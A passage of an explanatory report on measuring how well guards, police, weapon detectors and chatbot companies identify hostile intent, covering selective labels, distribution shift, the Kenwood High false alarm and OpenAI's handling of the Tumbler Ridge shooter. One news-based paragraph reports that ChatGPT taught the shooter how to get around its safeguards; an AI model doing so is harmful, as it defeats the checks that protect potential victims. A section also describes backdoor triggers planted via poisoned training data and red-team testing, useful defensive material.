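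Using the same records would penalize software that did better than the guards. A perfect program would flag all 100 hostile people, but the station would count 30 of these correct alarms as false because its records list those people as harmless. The program's measured precision would be 70 percent.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the reverse of this case in American courts, where the labels are missing for the people someone acted against. A judge who releases a defendant on bail finds out whether the defendant returns for trial, but a judge who keeps the defendant in jail cannot find out whether the defendant would have returned.

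A model trained on such records also learns to answer a narrower question than its builders intended. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the model estimates how likely an outcome is among people whom a human already judged likely to have it. At the station, the model learns which of the people who looked suspicious to a guard are hostile. It has no data on hostile people who never looked suspicious.

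*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) analyzes police searches, where officers learn whether a pedestrian carries contraband only if they search that person. If officers search Black pedestrians on weaker evidence than White pedestrians, they will find contraband on a smaller share of the Black pedestrians they search. A model trained on those searches could then reverse the officers' prejudice, rating Black pedestrians as lower risk than White pedestrians who behave in the same way.

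### Auditing people at random

The direct remedy is to check a random sample of the people the guards would have let pass. The station has 800 of them, 40 of whom are hostile. If the guards check 80, they can expect to find about four hostile people. Each person checked represents ten, so finding four suggests that about 40 of the 800 are hostile. Since the guards caught 60 hostile people, their estimated hit rate is 60/(60 + 40), or 60 percent.

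The correction is right on average but imprecise, because it depends on the few hostile people the guards find. In about nine audits out of ten, the guards would find between two and seven.

| Hostile people found among the 80 | Estimated number among the 800 | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 86% |
| 2 | 20 | 75% |
| 4 | 40 | 60% |
| 7 | 70 | 46% |

An audit that happened to find only one hostile person would give a hit rate of 86 percent, the same as the faulty records. Even if it found four, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 13 to 95 hostile people among the 800, which puts the hit rate between 39 and 82 percent. Auditing 320 people and finding 16 would narrow the range for the hit rate to roughly 50 to 69 percent.

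An audit also has to use the same check on everyone, and the checkers should not know who was picked at random. SPOT's random group broke both conditions. The check must also be able to reveal the truth, and a search that can find a knife cannot find a plan to push someone onto the tracks.

Random audits work poorly for very rare attacks. The rail system in the last section missed 10 attackers among about 9.9 million people it did not flag. An audit of 10,000 of those people would almost certainly find no attackers, which would be compatible with as many as 3,000 missed attackers. Audits suit more common offenses, such as theft or carrying a weapon. The law also limits audits, since an airport may search passengers at random but American police generally need a reason to stop someone.

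Differences between decision-makers can sometimes partly replace an audit. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants while a stricter judge releases 800 of 1,000. Researchers know how the 900 defendants the lenient judge released behaved. They have a model pick 100 of those 900 to detain, then compare the behavior of the remaining 800 with that of the 800 the strict judge released. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method "contraction". The method cannot evaluate a model that would release people whom even the lenient judge kept in jail.

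*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and estimated that a model could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.8 percent without jailing more people. Stations could use the same method if more and less cautious guards worked comparable shifts. A guard learns the truth only about the people they stop, so the most useful records would come from the guard who stops the most people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies the same idea to training models, because one decision-maker might have labeled a person whom another left unlabeled.

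### What police records leave out

Police records leave out the people officers watch but decide not to stop, and this can hide racial bias. Suppose officers see 1,000 White and 1,000 Black pedestrians, and 100 in each group behave threateningly. The officers stop all 200 of them, along with 100 Black pedestrians who are behaving normally, but no White pedestrians who are behaving normally. They use force on 20 of the threatening White people, 30 of the threatening Black people and 10 of the Black people who were behaving normally. The records would show that officers used force in 20% of stops for both groups.

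Officers used force on twice as many Black pedestrians as White ones, although the two groups behaved identically. But the records list 100 White stops with 20 uses of force and 200 Black stops with 40. Force follows 20 percent of stops in both groups, so a researcher with only these records would see no bias.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) worked out the general form of this distortion and estimated its size in New York City police stops from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in whom officers chose to stop estimated that they handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race, while the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic people that were discriminatory from 10 to 39 percent. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying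 racial discrimination in policing* (2020) reanalyzed New York stops and suggested that the usual approach may understate the effect of race on the risk of police force by a factor of ten or more.

These corrections depend on the share of stops that were themselves discriminatory, which cannot be determined from the records. Knox and colleagues took that share from a separate analysis and gave it as 32 percent for stops of Black people and 35 percent for stops of Hispanic people. They later published a *Corrigendum* about these values and a table of their estimates. The direction of the correction is therefore more certain than its size.

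Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend a narrower use of such records. They consider prosecutors deciding whether to charge people the police have already arrested. The arrests may be biased, but a researcher can still ask, as in a matched-pair test, whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the same report had described a person of another race. Records are enough to answer this question if, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the stated race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would have decided under either description. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability.

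In the pedestrian example, a researcher whose records stated who had been threatening could compare people who behaved alike, and would find force in 30 percent of the Black cases and 20 percent of the White ones. But the 10 uses of force against Black people who were behaving normally would still be left out, because the records contain no comparable White people. In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reply that real police data would satisfy the condition only by coincidence.

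Whether Gaebler and colleagues' condition is believable depends on which decision the records describe. It is believable for a prosecutor who reads only a written report, because the researcher can read everything the prosecutor knew. An officer on the street reacts to a face, a tone of voice and a movement of the hand, then writes a short account. An intent-recognition system that watches the street is in the officer's position, and a company that scores it against police stops will be using records that leave out some of what the officer saw and heard.

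Some researchers look for situations that remove the bias at its source. Knox and colleagues describe a method that compares traffic stops before and after sunset, which assumes that officers can't easily see a driver's race in the dark. A company has an easier option because its software can store a score for everyone it monitors, including people nobody stopped.

### Recordings with a known ending

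Testers can avoid part of the problem by starting from events whose outcome they know and working backwards. Mishara, Bardon and Dupont (2016), in *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk*, did this with suicide attempts in the Montreal metro. Suicidal intent is not hostile intent, but the observer's task is similar, since both require inferring from a few minutes of behavior what someone is about to do.

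Mishara and colleagues first studied recordings of 60 suicide attempts at their own pace and listed behaviors that preceded the attempts. They then collected 63 five-minute clips that stopped before an attempt, and 56 clips from the same cameras at the same time of day and day of the week, when no attempt took place. Thirty-three students with ten minutes of instruction watched the clips once, without rewinding. To keep observation separate from interpretation, the students only ticked which of 13 behaviors they saw and did not have to judge whether anyone was suicidal.

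Two behaviors, pacing between the wall and the safety line and leaving an object on the platform, occurred in 24 percent of the clips before an attempt and in none of the comparison clips. If any listed behavior counts as an alarm, the hit rate is 52 percent (33 of 63) and the false-alarm rate is 18 percent (10 of 56). These rates give a d′ of about 1, roughly what viewers achieved on the Nottingham crime clips.

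The 24 percent detection rate with no false alarms is less impressive than it sounds. With 56 comparison clips, a true false-alarm rate of 5 percent could still produce none. If each of Montreal's 68 stations had two platforms and opened for 19 hours a day, the network would generate about 11 million five-minute clips a year. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then mean about 11,000 false alarms a year, against perhaps four correct ones from the 15 or so attempts. The researchers also drew up their list of behaviors from largely the same attempts on which they tested it, which tends to inflate the result.

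Even here, the label records what a person did rather than what they intended. Three quarters of the people in the first study showed some sign of ambivalence, and 38 percent let at least one train go by. Others may have come to a platform with the same intention and gone home, and their clips would be labeled harmless. A test built from footage of stabbings would likewise label people who came to attack but didn't as harmless. Attackers also try to look ordinary, which may make the signs harder to find.

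### When the raters disagree

Where no outcome exists, testers often ask several people to label each clip. They usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each call 10 percent of clips suspicious. If each picked those clips at random, they would still agree on 82 percent of all clips (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly by both saying "harmless." If they actually agree on 90 percent, kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

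In the Montreal study, the students' agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for leaving an object on the platform, 0.61 for walking back and forth to the safety line, 0.41 for "strange" behavior, 0.27 for agitation and 0.08 for seeming anxious or depressed. The students agreed much more about what people did than about their state of mind, which is closer to what an intent label has to capture. The researchers had also dropped four raters who saw someone anxious or strange in nearly every clip. Excluding such people makes sense when hiring camera operators, but dropping them after the fact probably made the remaining group look more consistent.

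SPOT depended heavily on these vaguer signs. Of 25 officers whom GAO interviewed, 21 said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently. Officers made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO measured, and part of the variation may reflect differences in passengers. TSA had not tested whether two officers who watched the same passenger would give the same points.

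Testers can cautiously use agreement among experts to fill in missing labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses the experts' judgment as the label where they decide consistently and observed outcomes elsewhere. In its simulations, this method worked best in every case except its own failure mode. Like any model trained on human ratings, it reproduces the errors its raters share.

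A majority vote hides disagreement among raters. Suppose raters unanimously call 20 of 100 clips hostile and 60 harmless, and split over the other 20. A system flags 18 of the 20 agreed hostile clips and 10 of the disputed ones. If the disputed clips it flagged were all hostile and the other 10 all harmless, its hit rate would be 28/30, or 93 percent. If the reverse were true, its hit rate would be 18/30, or 60 percent. The tester can honestly report a hit rate between 60 and 93 percent, and add that the system found 90 percent of the clips that all raters called hostile.

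### Reporting a range

The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 encounters at the station, where 790 people were not stopped and never came to attention later. The tester can report the range of answers that the records alone establish, then show how much each added assumption or piece of evidence narrows it.

| What the tester assumes or adds | Possible hit rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the 790 people | 7–86% |
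| Unstopped people are no more often hostile than stopped ones | 20–86% |
| A random audit of 80 unstopped people finds 4 hostile | 39–82% |
| A random audit of 320 unstopped people finds 16 hostile | 50–69% |

The first range runs from 60 of 860 hostile people caught, if all of the 790 were hostile, to 60 of 70, if none were. The second assumption is that at most 30 percent of the 800 were hostile, which is the rate among those the guards stopped. That is plausible if the guards have any skill. The last two rows are 95 percent confidence intervals. They require a check that reveals who was hostile, but no assumption about the guards' skill.

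*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the problem more generally. When the human decision-maker knew things that the records omit, the data can often support only a range. A single figure requires two strong assumptions. First, among cases that look alike on record, the choice of whom to check must be unrelated to the truth, which fails if a guard stops people because of a look in their eyes. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being checked, which fails if guards never stop elderly passengers.

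Methods for this situation are still improving. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new techniques that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and applied to a criminal justice case. Better statistics can extract more information from the labels a tester has, but they cannot supply labels that nobody collected. A seller who quotes the station's 86 percent without a range has assumed that every hostile person the guards let pass was later identified.

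## What changes between the test and a real encounter?

Even if testers knew the intent of every person in a test set, they would learn only how the system handled those people, in those places, on those days. The 1 percent false-alarm rate in the rail example might come from clips filmed at four stations in spring. In January, the same software might be used at a fifth station, where the cameras hang lower and half the passengers have a hand inside a coat.

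Distribution shift can change the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which together determine precision. Some of these changes are easy to notice and correct, but others don't show up in the system's records.

### Kinds of distribution shift

The simplest changes come from new places and sensors. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, gives the example of a model that fails in freezing weather because its training data included none. Dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can also change the data, often too slowly to notice.

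If a new camera adds half a standard deviation to the hostility score of everyone it films, the rail system's sensitivity (d′) stays at 3.6, because the scores of hostile and harmless people rise by the same amount. But if nobody moves the threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent, or from 100,000 false alarms to roughly 340,000. The network's operator would notice the increase and could choose a new threshold using only footage of ordinary passengers.

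A difference between acted and real behavior is harder to catch. Suppose a system has a 90 percent hit rate in tests with actors, but real attackers, who are trying not to stand out, produce one standard deviation less evidence than the actors. The hit rate drops to about 61 percent. The false-alarm rate doesn't change, so the alarms look the same as before.

The base rate can change even if the system works as well as it did in the test. A weapon detector that moves from a prison's visiting hall to a primary school will probably meet fewer people with weapons, so a smaller share of its alarms will be correct.

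Sometimes the link between behavior and intent changes. If 40 percent of attackers and 2 percent of harmless people run on an ordinary day, running multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker by 20. If 80 percent of harmless people run during an evacuation, and attackers still run 40 percent of the time, running halves those odds and standing still triples them. A system that learned on ordinary days would flag most of the crowd for running.

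People also change their behavior in response to the system. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that school officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold laptops above their heads as they pass the weapon detectors, because laptops often set off the detectors. Software like that in the London Underground trial, which issued an alert when someone raised their arms, would flag every student who did this.

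Opponents react too, and they look for the system's weakest point. In April 2024 a student at a Dallas high school walked through the metal detectors and later shot a classmate. Blad reports that a shooting there the following year injured four people, and that a classmate had opened a locked side door for the gunman. A hit rate measured at the front entrance would not have accounted for him. The National Academies chapter lists camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to fool an AI system without breaking into its computers. Average accuracy over many kinds of attack is a poor guide to performance against such opponents, because they will choose the kind that works.

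### Attackers that a programmer invented

The gap between test and use is especially serious for military intention recognition because few real attacks are available to learn from. Biswas and Nene tested their neural network in a simulation where dots moved near a landmass that the system had to protect. A user steered one of the dots, and when the user made an attack, the network highlighted later attacks that followed a similar pattern. The paper describes this as learning from experience, but the network learned from a simulated attack by a user steering a dot.

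People in a real harbor choose their movements to carry out a purpose or to hide it, whereas a simulated boat follows a rule that a programmer wrote for its assigned purpose. Suppose the rules send attackers toward the harbor at 25 to 35 knots and have fishing boats wander at 5 to 12. A model can then score 100 percent by checking whether a boat is faster than 18 knots. In a real harbor, that model would flag a pilot boat hurrying out to meet a tanker and miss an attacker who came in at 8 knots among the fishing fleet.

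Adding a million more simulated tracks or setting some aside for testing wouldn't help, because all the tracks follow the same rule. If the programmer made the attackers and fishing boats overlap in speed, the model's accuracy would fall. Either way, the score mostly measures how different the programmer made the boats. If military officers label the tracks instead, the model learns the officers' rules, along with any errors they share.

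A simulator also contains only the situations its programmer thought of. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that fighters might also have been using, while the ship that shot it down was in a gun battle. That combination would have appeared in a model's training only if somebody had written it into the simulator.

Biswas and Nene's design has a further problem at sea, where the number of vessels keeps changing. Each network handles a fixed number of objects, so a scene with six boats needs a different network from a scene with five. The number of renumbered copies of each training scene also grows, from 120 with five boats to about 3.6 million with ten.

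Real data can fix part of this. Large ships broadcast their position and identity, so there are plenty of recorded tracks, nearly all of them harmless. A tester can run a simulator-trained model on those tracks to measure a realistic false-alarm rate. Measuring the hit rate would still require invented attackers, or naval crews who play attackers in real boats during an exercise.

### From one video collection to another

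Violence detectors have a similar problem with real footage. Hockey Fight, a collection that researchers have often used, contains 1,000 clips from National Hockey League games, half of them with fights. A model trained on it can learn what a fight between two men in helmets and gloves looks like. Movies Fight takes its fights from action films and its peaceful clips from collections of other activities, so a model could do well on it by learning to recognize action films.

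Training a model on one collection and testing it on another exposes such shortcuts, but part of the drop in score may have another cause. Suppose a model trained on hockey gets 97 percent of hockey clips right and 68 percent of clips from street cameras. Some of that 29-point drop may occur because street clips are darker and harder for any model. The tester can check by training a second model on other street clips and testing it on the original street test clips. If the second model gets 80 percent right, 17 points of the drop come from the harder material and 12 from the change of collection.

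Even a detector that still worked outside the test would recognize only fights in progress. Neither the fight clips nor the non-fight clips show someone about to start a fight, unless they were designed to end before the violence, like the British street-camera clips that Peng and colleagues used.

### The bag of chips at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, four Black students at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, were eating chips outside after football practice. Omnilert, software that searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged one of them, a 16-year-old boy. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

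| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

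*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the police response alleged in the students' lawsuit. Eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." If a boy had run because the drawn guns frightened him, the police would have had another sign of hostile intent.

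Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text message canceling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district said it had trained administrators in person, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance logs. They recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year.

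The inspector general attributed the software's alarm to the position and angle of the boy's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way the boy held it. Either way, he was holding a snack at hip height in the evening. People commonly do that at schools, so a test of false alarms needs many such scenes, filmed in bad light.

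The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, because it analyzes a moving object and not a person's race or gender. That is weak evidence, since software can make more errors with one group without having race as an input, for example if dark skin gives less contrast with an object in dim light. Comparing false-alarm rates for Black and White students would be a better check. The boy's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been White, which no test of the software can answer.

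The district stresses that Omnilert's alerts concern objects, not individuals. The software produced an image of something that might be a gun. By the time the police set out, the report described a suspicious person, and the officers treated four teenagers as a threat. People inferred the intent at each step. Object-detection software becomes an intent-recognition system when people use its output this way.

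A test of the software and its reviewers would have counted the Kenwood alert as a false alarm that staff caught within two minutes. The failure came afterwards, and could have been found with a drill in which someone sends a test alert, cancels it and checks whether anyone still calls the police.

On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. *Omnilert Litigation*, published by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that Omnilert's own human reviewers missed the error and passed the alert on. The district's timeline doesn't mention this review. The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The court has not yet decided whether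 the allegations are true.

The Kenwood alert was one of thousands that the district's staff had received since 2023. The Banner reports that fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If every real threat led to a call, the precision of the software's alerts was below 1 percent. Even so, each camera may rarely raise an alert. If the district's 7,000 cameras had raised 5,000 alerts over a year and a half, each would have averaged about one every two years. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another alert sent officers to Parkville High School in the same county, where they found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

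### Real guns and missing intent

Weapon detectors also find real guns. Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, installed Evolv walk-through scanners in 2025. About four months after a fatal shooting there, the scanners detected a loaded, stolen gun in an 18-year-old student's backpack. According to NewsChannel 5's *Antioch High School student arrested for taking gun to school Tuesday*, he told police that he often took the gun to his after-school job for protection and had forgotten to remove it. The detection was correct and may have prevented serious harm, but if his account is true, he had no hostile intent.

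Security Informed describes a case from Hobbs, New Mexico, in November 2023. ZeroEyes, whose software searches camera footage for guns, alerted the police to people with firearms in the parking lot of a public pool. They were shooting sporting clays dangerously close to a street. Officers detained them and charged one of them, which seems a good result, though nothing suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone.

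During the Antioch school shooting in January 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software was running on the school's cameras but raised no alert before a student opened fire in the cafeteria and killed a 16-year-old. According to the company, WPLN reports, the software later did alert on police officers who drew their guns in response. That alert would count as correct in a test of gun detection but as a false alarm in a test of hostile intent.

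Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the gun had not been visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized by the system." That may be accurate, depending on what counts as a case. If 20 people bring guns into schools, five guns appear on camera and the software flags all five, it has detected 100 percent of the visible guns but only 25 percent of the armed people. A school that wants to stop shootings needs the second number. A survivor sued Omnilert in May 2026. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the case depends partly on whether the company, which had advertised detection "before a shot is fired," disclosed how much the software depends on camera placement, lighting and the distance to the weapon.

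Two published counts of ZeroEyes's gun detections leave out how many guns the software missed and how many harmless objects it flagged. *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026), a company press release in Police Magazine, cites more than 1,000 "confirmed real world firearm detections." In Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), a spokesperson gives the figure as more than 1,000 fake and real guns. Undark also reports that there appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapon detectors work in schools or elsewhere.

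### Holding out whole sites and periods

The most useful change to an ordinary test is to divide the data differently. If a company splits its clips at random, footage from the same camera ends up in both the training and the test set, and the model can recognize the background, the lighting or even the same commuters. To estimate performance at a new station, the tester should keep all footage from some stations out of training. The tester can also train on the first half of the year and test on the second half, which brings in different clothes, weather and events.

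The average over the held-out stations can hide a station with a much higher false-alarm rate. If five stations have false-alarm rates of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 6.8 percent, the average is 2 percent, a rate that none of them has. A buyer needs all five numbers and, if possible, the reason the last one is so high.

The number of sites limits what such a test can prove, no matter how many clips each site supplies. Suppose the system meets its target at all 20 held-out stations. If it would miss that target at 14 percent of all stations, the chance of it passing at 20 randomly chosen ones is 0.86²⁰, or about 5 percent. So a perfect record at 20 stations doesn't rule out failure at about one station in seven. This estimate assumes that the 20 are a fair sample, but companies often get their footage from customers who were willing to share it.

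Attacks are so rare that most held-out stations will have none. Site-by-site testing is therefore mainly a check on false alarms.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

A model trained on equal numbers of attackers and harmless people gives scores that assume an attacker is as common as anyone else. If hostile people behave as they did in training, and so do harmless people, the tester can correct the score with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

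new odds = old odds × [*p*ₙ / (1 − *p*ₙ)] / [*p*ₒ / (1 − *p*ₒ)]

Here *p*ₒ is the base rate in training and *p*ₙ is the base rate in use. A score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. If the base rate is one half in training but 1 in 100,000 in use, the odds fall to about 9 to 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 11,000 that the person is an attacker. The correction makes the score match the real probability but doesn't change how people are ranked.

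It also requires the real base rate, which nobody knows. In principle, the tester can work it out from the share of people the system flags, *a*. Since *a* = *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate, rearranging gives

*p* = (*a* − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This method fails badly when attacks are rare. If the tester believes the rail system's false-alarm rate is 1 percent when it is really 1.1 percent, the formula gives about 11,000 attackers among the 10 million passengers instead of the actual 100. The method suits offenses common enough that small errors in the false-alarm rate have little effect on the estimate.

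### Role-players, unfamiliar cases and monitoring

Testers can hire people to try to beat the system. The National Academies chapter recommends such "red teams" to uncover likely attacks, which developers can then add to training and testing. Role-players who know how a system works are closer to a determined opponent than actors who follow a script. The buyer learns more if these role-players get past the system eight times in ten after a day's practice than if they fail every time, because a real attacker may have more time or a better idea.

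Some weaknesses are almost impossible to find this way. An opponent who can tamper with training data may plant a "backdoor", which makes the model fail only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular pattern on a jacket. The chapter calls testing every possible trigger intractable and suggests that testers simulate such an attack and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

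A system could also hand unfamiliar cases to a person instead of scoring them. According to the chapter, however, AI models cannot reliably detect when an input is outside their training data, and even noise invisible to the human eye can mislead them. Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to intent, because most unfamiliar people are harmless. A passenger in a carnival costume or on crutches may look unlike anyone in the training set, while an attacker who walks in with the commuters resembles thousands of people in it.

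Monitoring after deployment catches problems that noticeably change the number of alarms. The camera that more than triples false alarms would be obvious within a day. But the fall in the hit rate from 90 to 61 percent would remove only 29 alarms from about 100,000, a total that varies by about 300 through chance alone. Staff could watch the alarm count for years without noticing that the system now misses four attackers in ten instead of one. To detect that, they would have to keep sending role-players through the station, and the realism of those tests would depend on how well the role-players imitate attackers.

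Retraining on new cases keeps a model current, but it happens after the harm, and an adversary can exploit it. Biswas and Nene's system retrains itself after an attack it failed to flag, which is too late to prevent the first attack of each kind. The National Academies chapter adds that an adversary may manipulate the data used for retraining. A hostile navy could send unarmed boats along the same route every week until the model learns to treat boats there as harmless, then attack along that route.

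## How well do chatbot companies identify users who plan violence?

Some users type out what they plan to do, which gives a chatbot company evidence that a station guard lacks. But people also type violent things when they are writing a thriller, reading the news or furious with a neighbor. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both search conversations for signs of planned violence and report some users to the police. Neither has published its hit rate or precision, so outsiders have to judge their performance from individual cases and a few totals.

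### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a four-stage process. First, software scans what users write and do. Second, trained reviewers read the flagged conversations in context, along with the user's earlier behavior, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Third, investigators use structured criteria to assess the risk in a small number of cases, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. Fourth, OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The company reasonably explains that it uses human reviewers because software may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance."

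The police hear about a user only if every stage passes the case on. For example, if the software flags 80 percent of the users who plan an attack, reviewers escalate 70 percent of those, and investigators refer 60 percent of the escalated cases, the police hear about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent, of the users who plan an attack. A published hit rate for the software alone would be 80 percent, more than twice as high.

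OpenAI bans users on less evidence than it needs to report them to the police. That makes sense, since losing an account is much less serious than a visit from armed officers, but a ban doesn't stop a user from carrying out the plan.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

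On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that in June the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. She explained that the company had since loosened its criteria because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after her name became public.

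Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for the company's failure to report a mass shooter in Canada. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote in a letter published on April 24 (Tumbler RidgeLines, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026). That month, victims' families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026).

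Outsiders have seen only part of what OpenAI's staff saw. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist has revealed some of the shooter's conversations, and that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its practices and its products' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI is contesting the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026).

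### What one known miss can show

In this case, the software found the account and some employees recognized the danger. The failure came when managers applied the threshold for calling the police. The second account shows that a ban may not keep someone off ChatGPT.

One miss cannot show how often the process misses attackers, because that also depends on how many it catches. It also cannot show whether the threshold for reporting was too high. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 accounts a year with content as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, and two of their owners go on to kill someone. Reporting all 1,000 owners to the police would include 998 people who would not kill anyone. That might still be the right policy, but choosing it requires knowing roughly how many such people there are, which news coverage of attacks would not reveal, and how a police visit would affect them.

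O'Leary's assurance that the new criteria would catch this account is weak evidence that they work, because the company already knew how the case had ended. The Montreal metro study of suicide attempts had a similar weakness. O'Leary also wrote in her letter that OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago," so the company may have loosened them before the shooting. If it did, rechecking accounts it had already banned for violence might have turned up this one.

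The June 2025 judgment was correct in the narrow sense that no attack was imminent. The attack came eight months later, and Van Rootselaar may not yet have decided in June to carry one out. A rule that requires an imminent risk will miss anyone whose plan is still months away, however well staff apply it. The US military's definition of hostile intent avoids this problem because "imminent" need not mean immediate, but it is vaguer as a result.

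A report to the police might not have prevented the killings. According to Mother Jones (2026), Van Rootselaar had a history of involuntary hospitalization, police went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and they once confiscated guns from the house, though the family later got them back. Her conversations with ChatGPT might have changed how the police saw this record, or the police might have added them to it without doing anything more.

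### Over 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots." *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the announcement does not give the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a total for any earlier quarter. The announcement also omits how many flags the reviewers read and how many attackers the company knows it missed.

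ChatGPT had more than 800 million users in the spring of 2026, according to Mother Jones, so OpenAI's 200 referrals covered about one user in 4 million. The hit rate depends on how many users were planning serious violence, which nobody knows. The table shows the highest possible hit rate, assuming all 200 referrals were correct.

| Share of users planning serious violence | Number of users | Highest possible hit rate |
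|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 800 | 25% |
| 1 in 4 million | 200 | 100% |

The figure could therefore come from a nearly perfect system or from one that misses almost everyone. A higher figure next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, because it could result from a lower threshold, more users or more people planning violence.

OpenAI publishes more precise totals for other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation between January and June 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data. The page gives no count of referrals for planned violence.

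### Why an arrest does not confirm intent

OpenAI supported its statement about disrupted plots with links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused him of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

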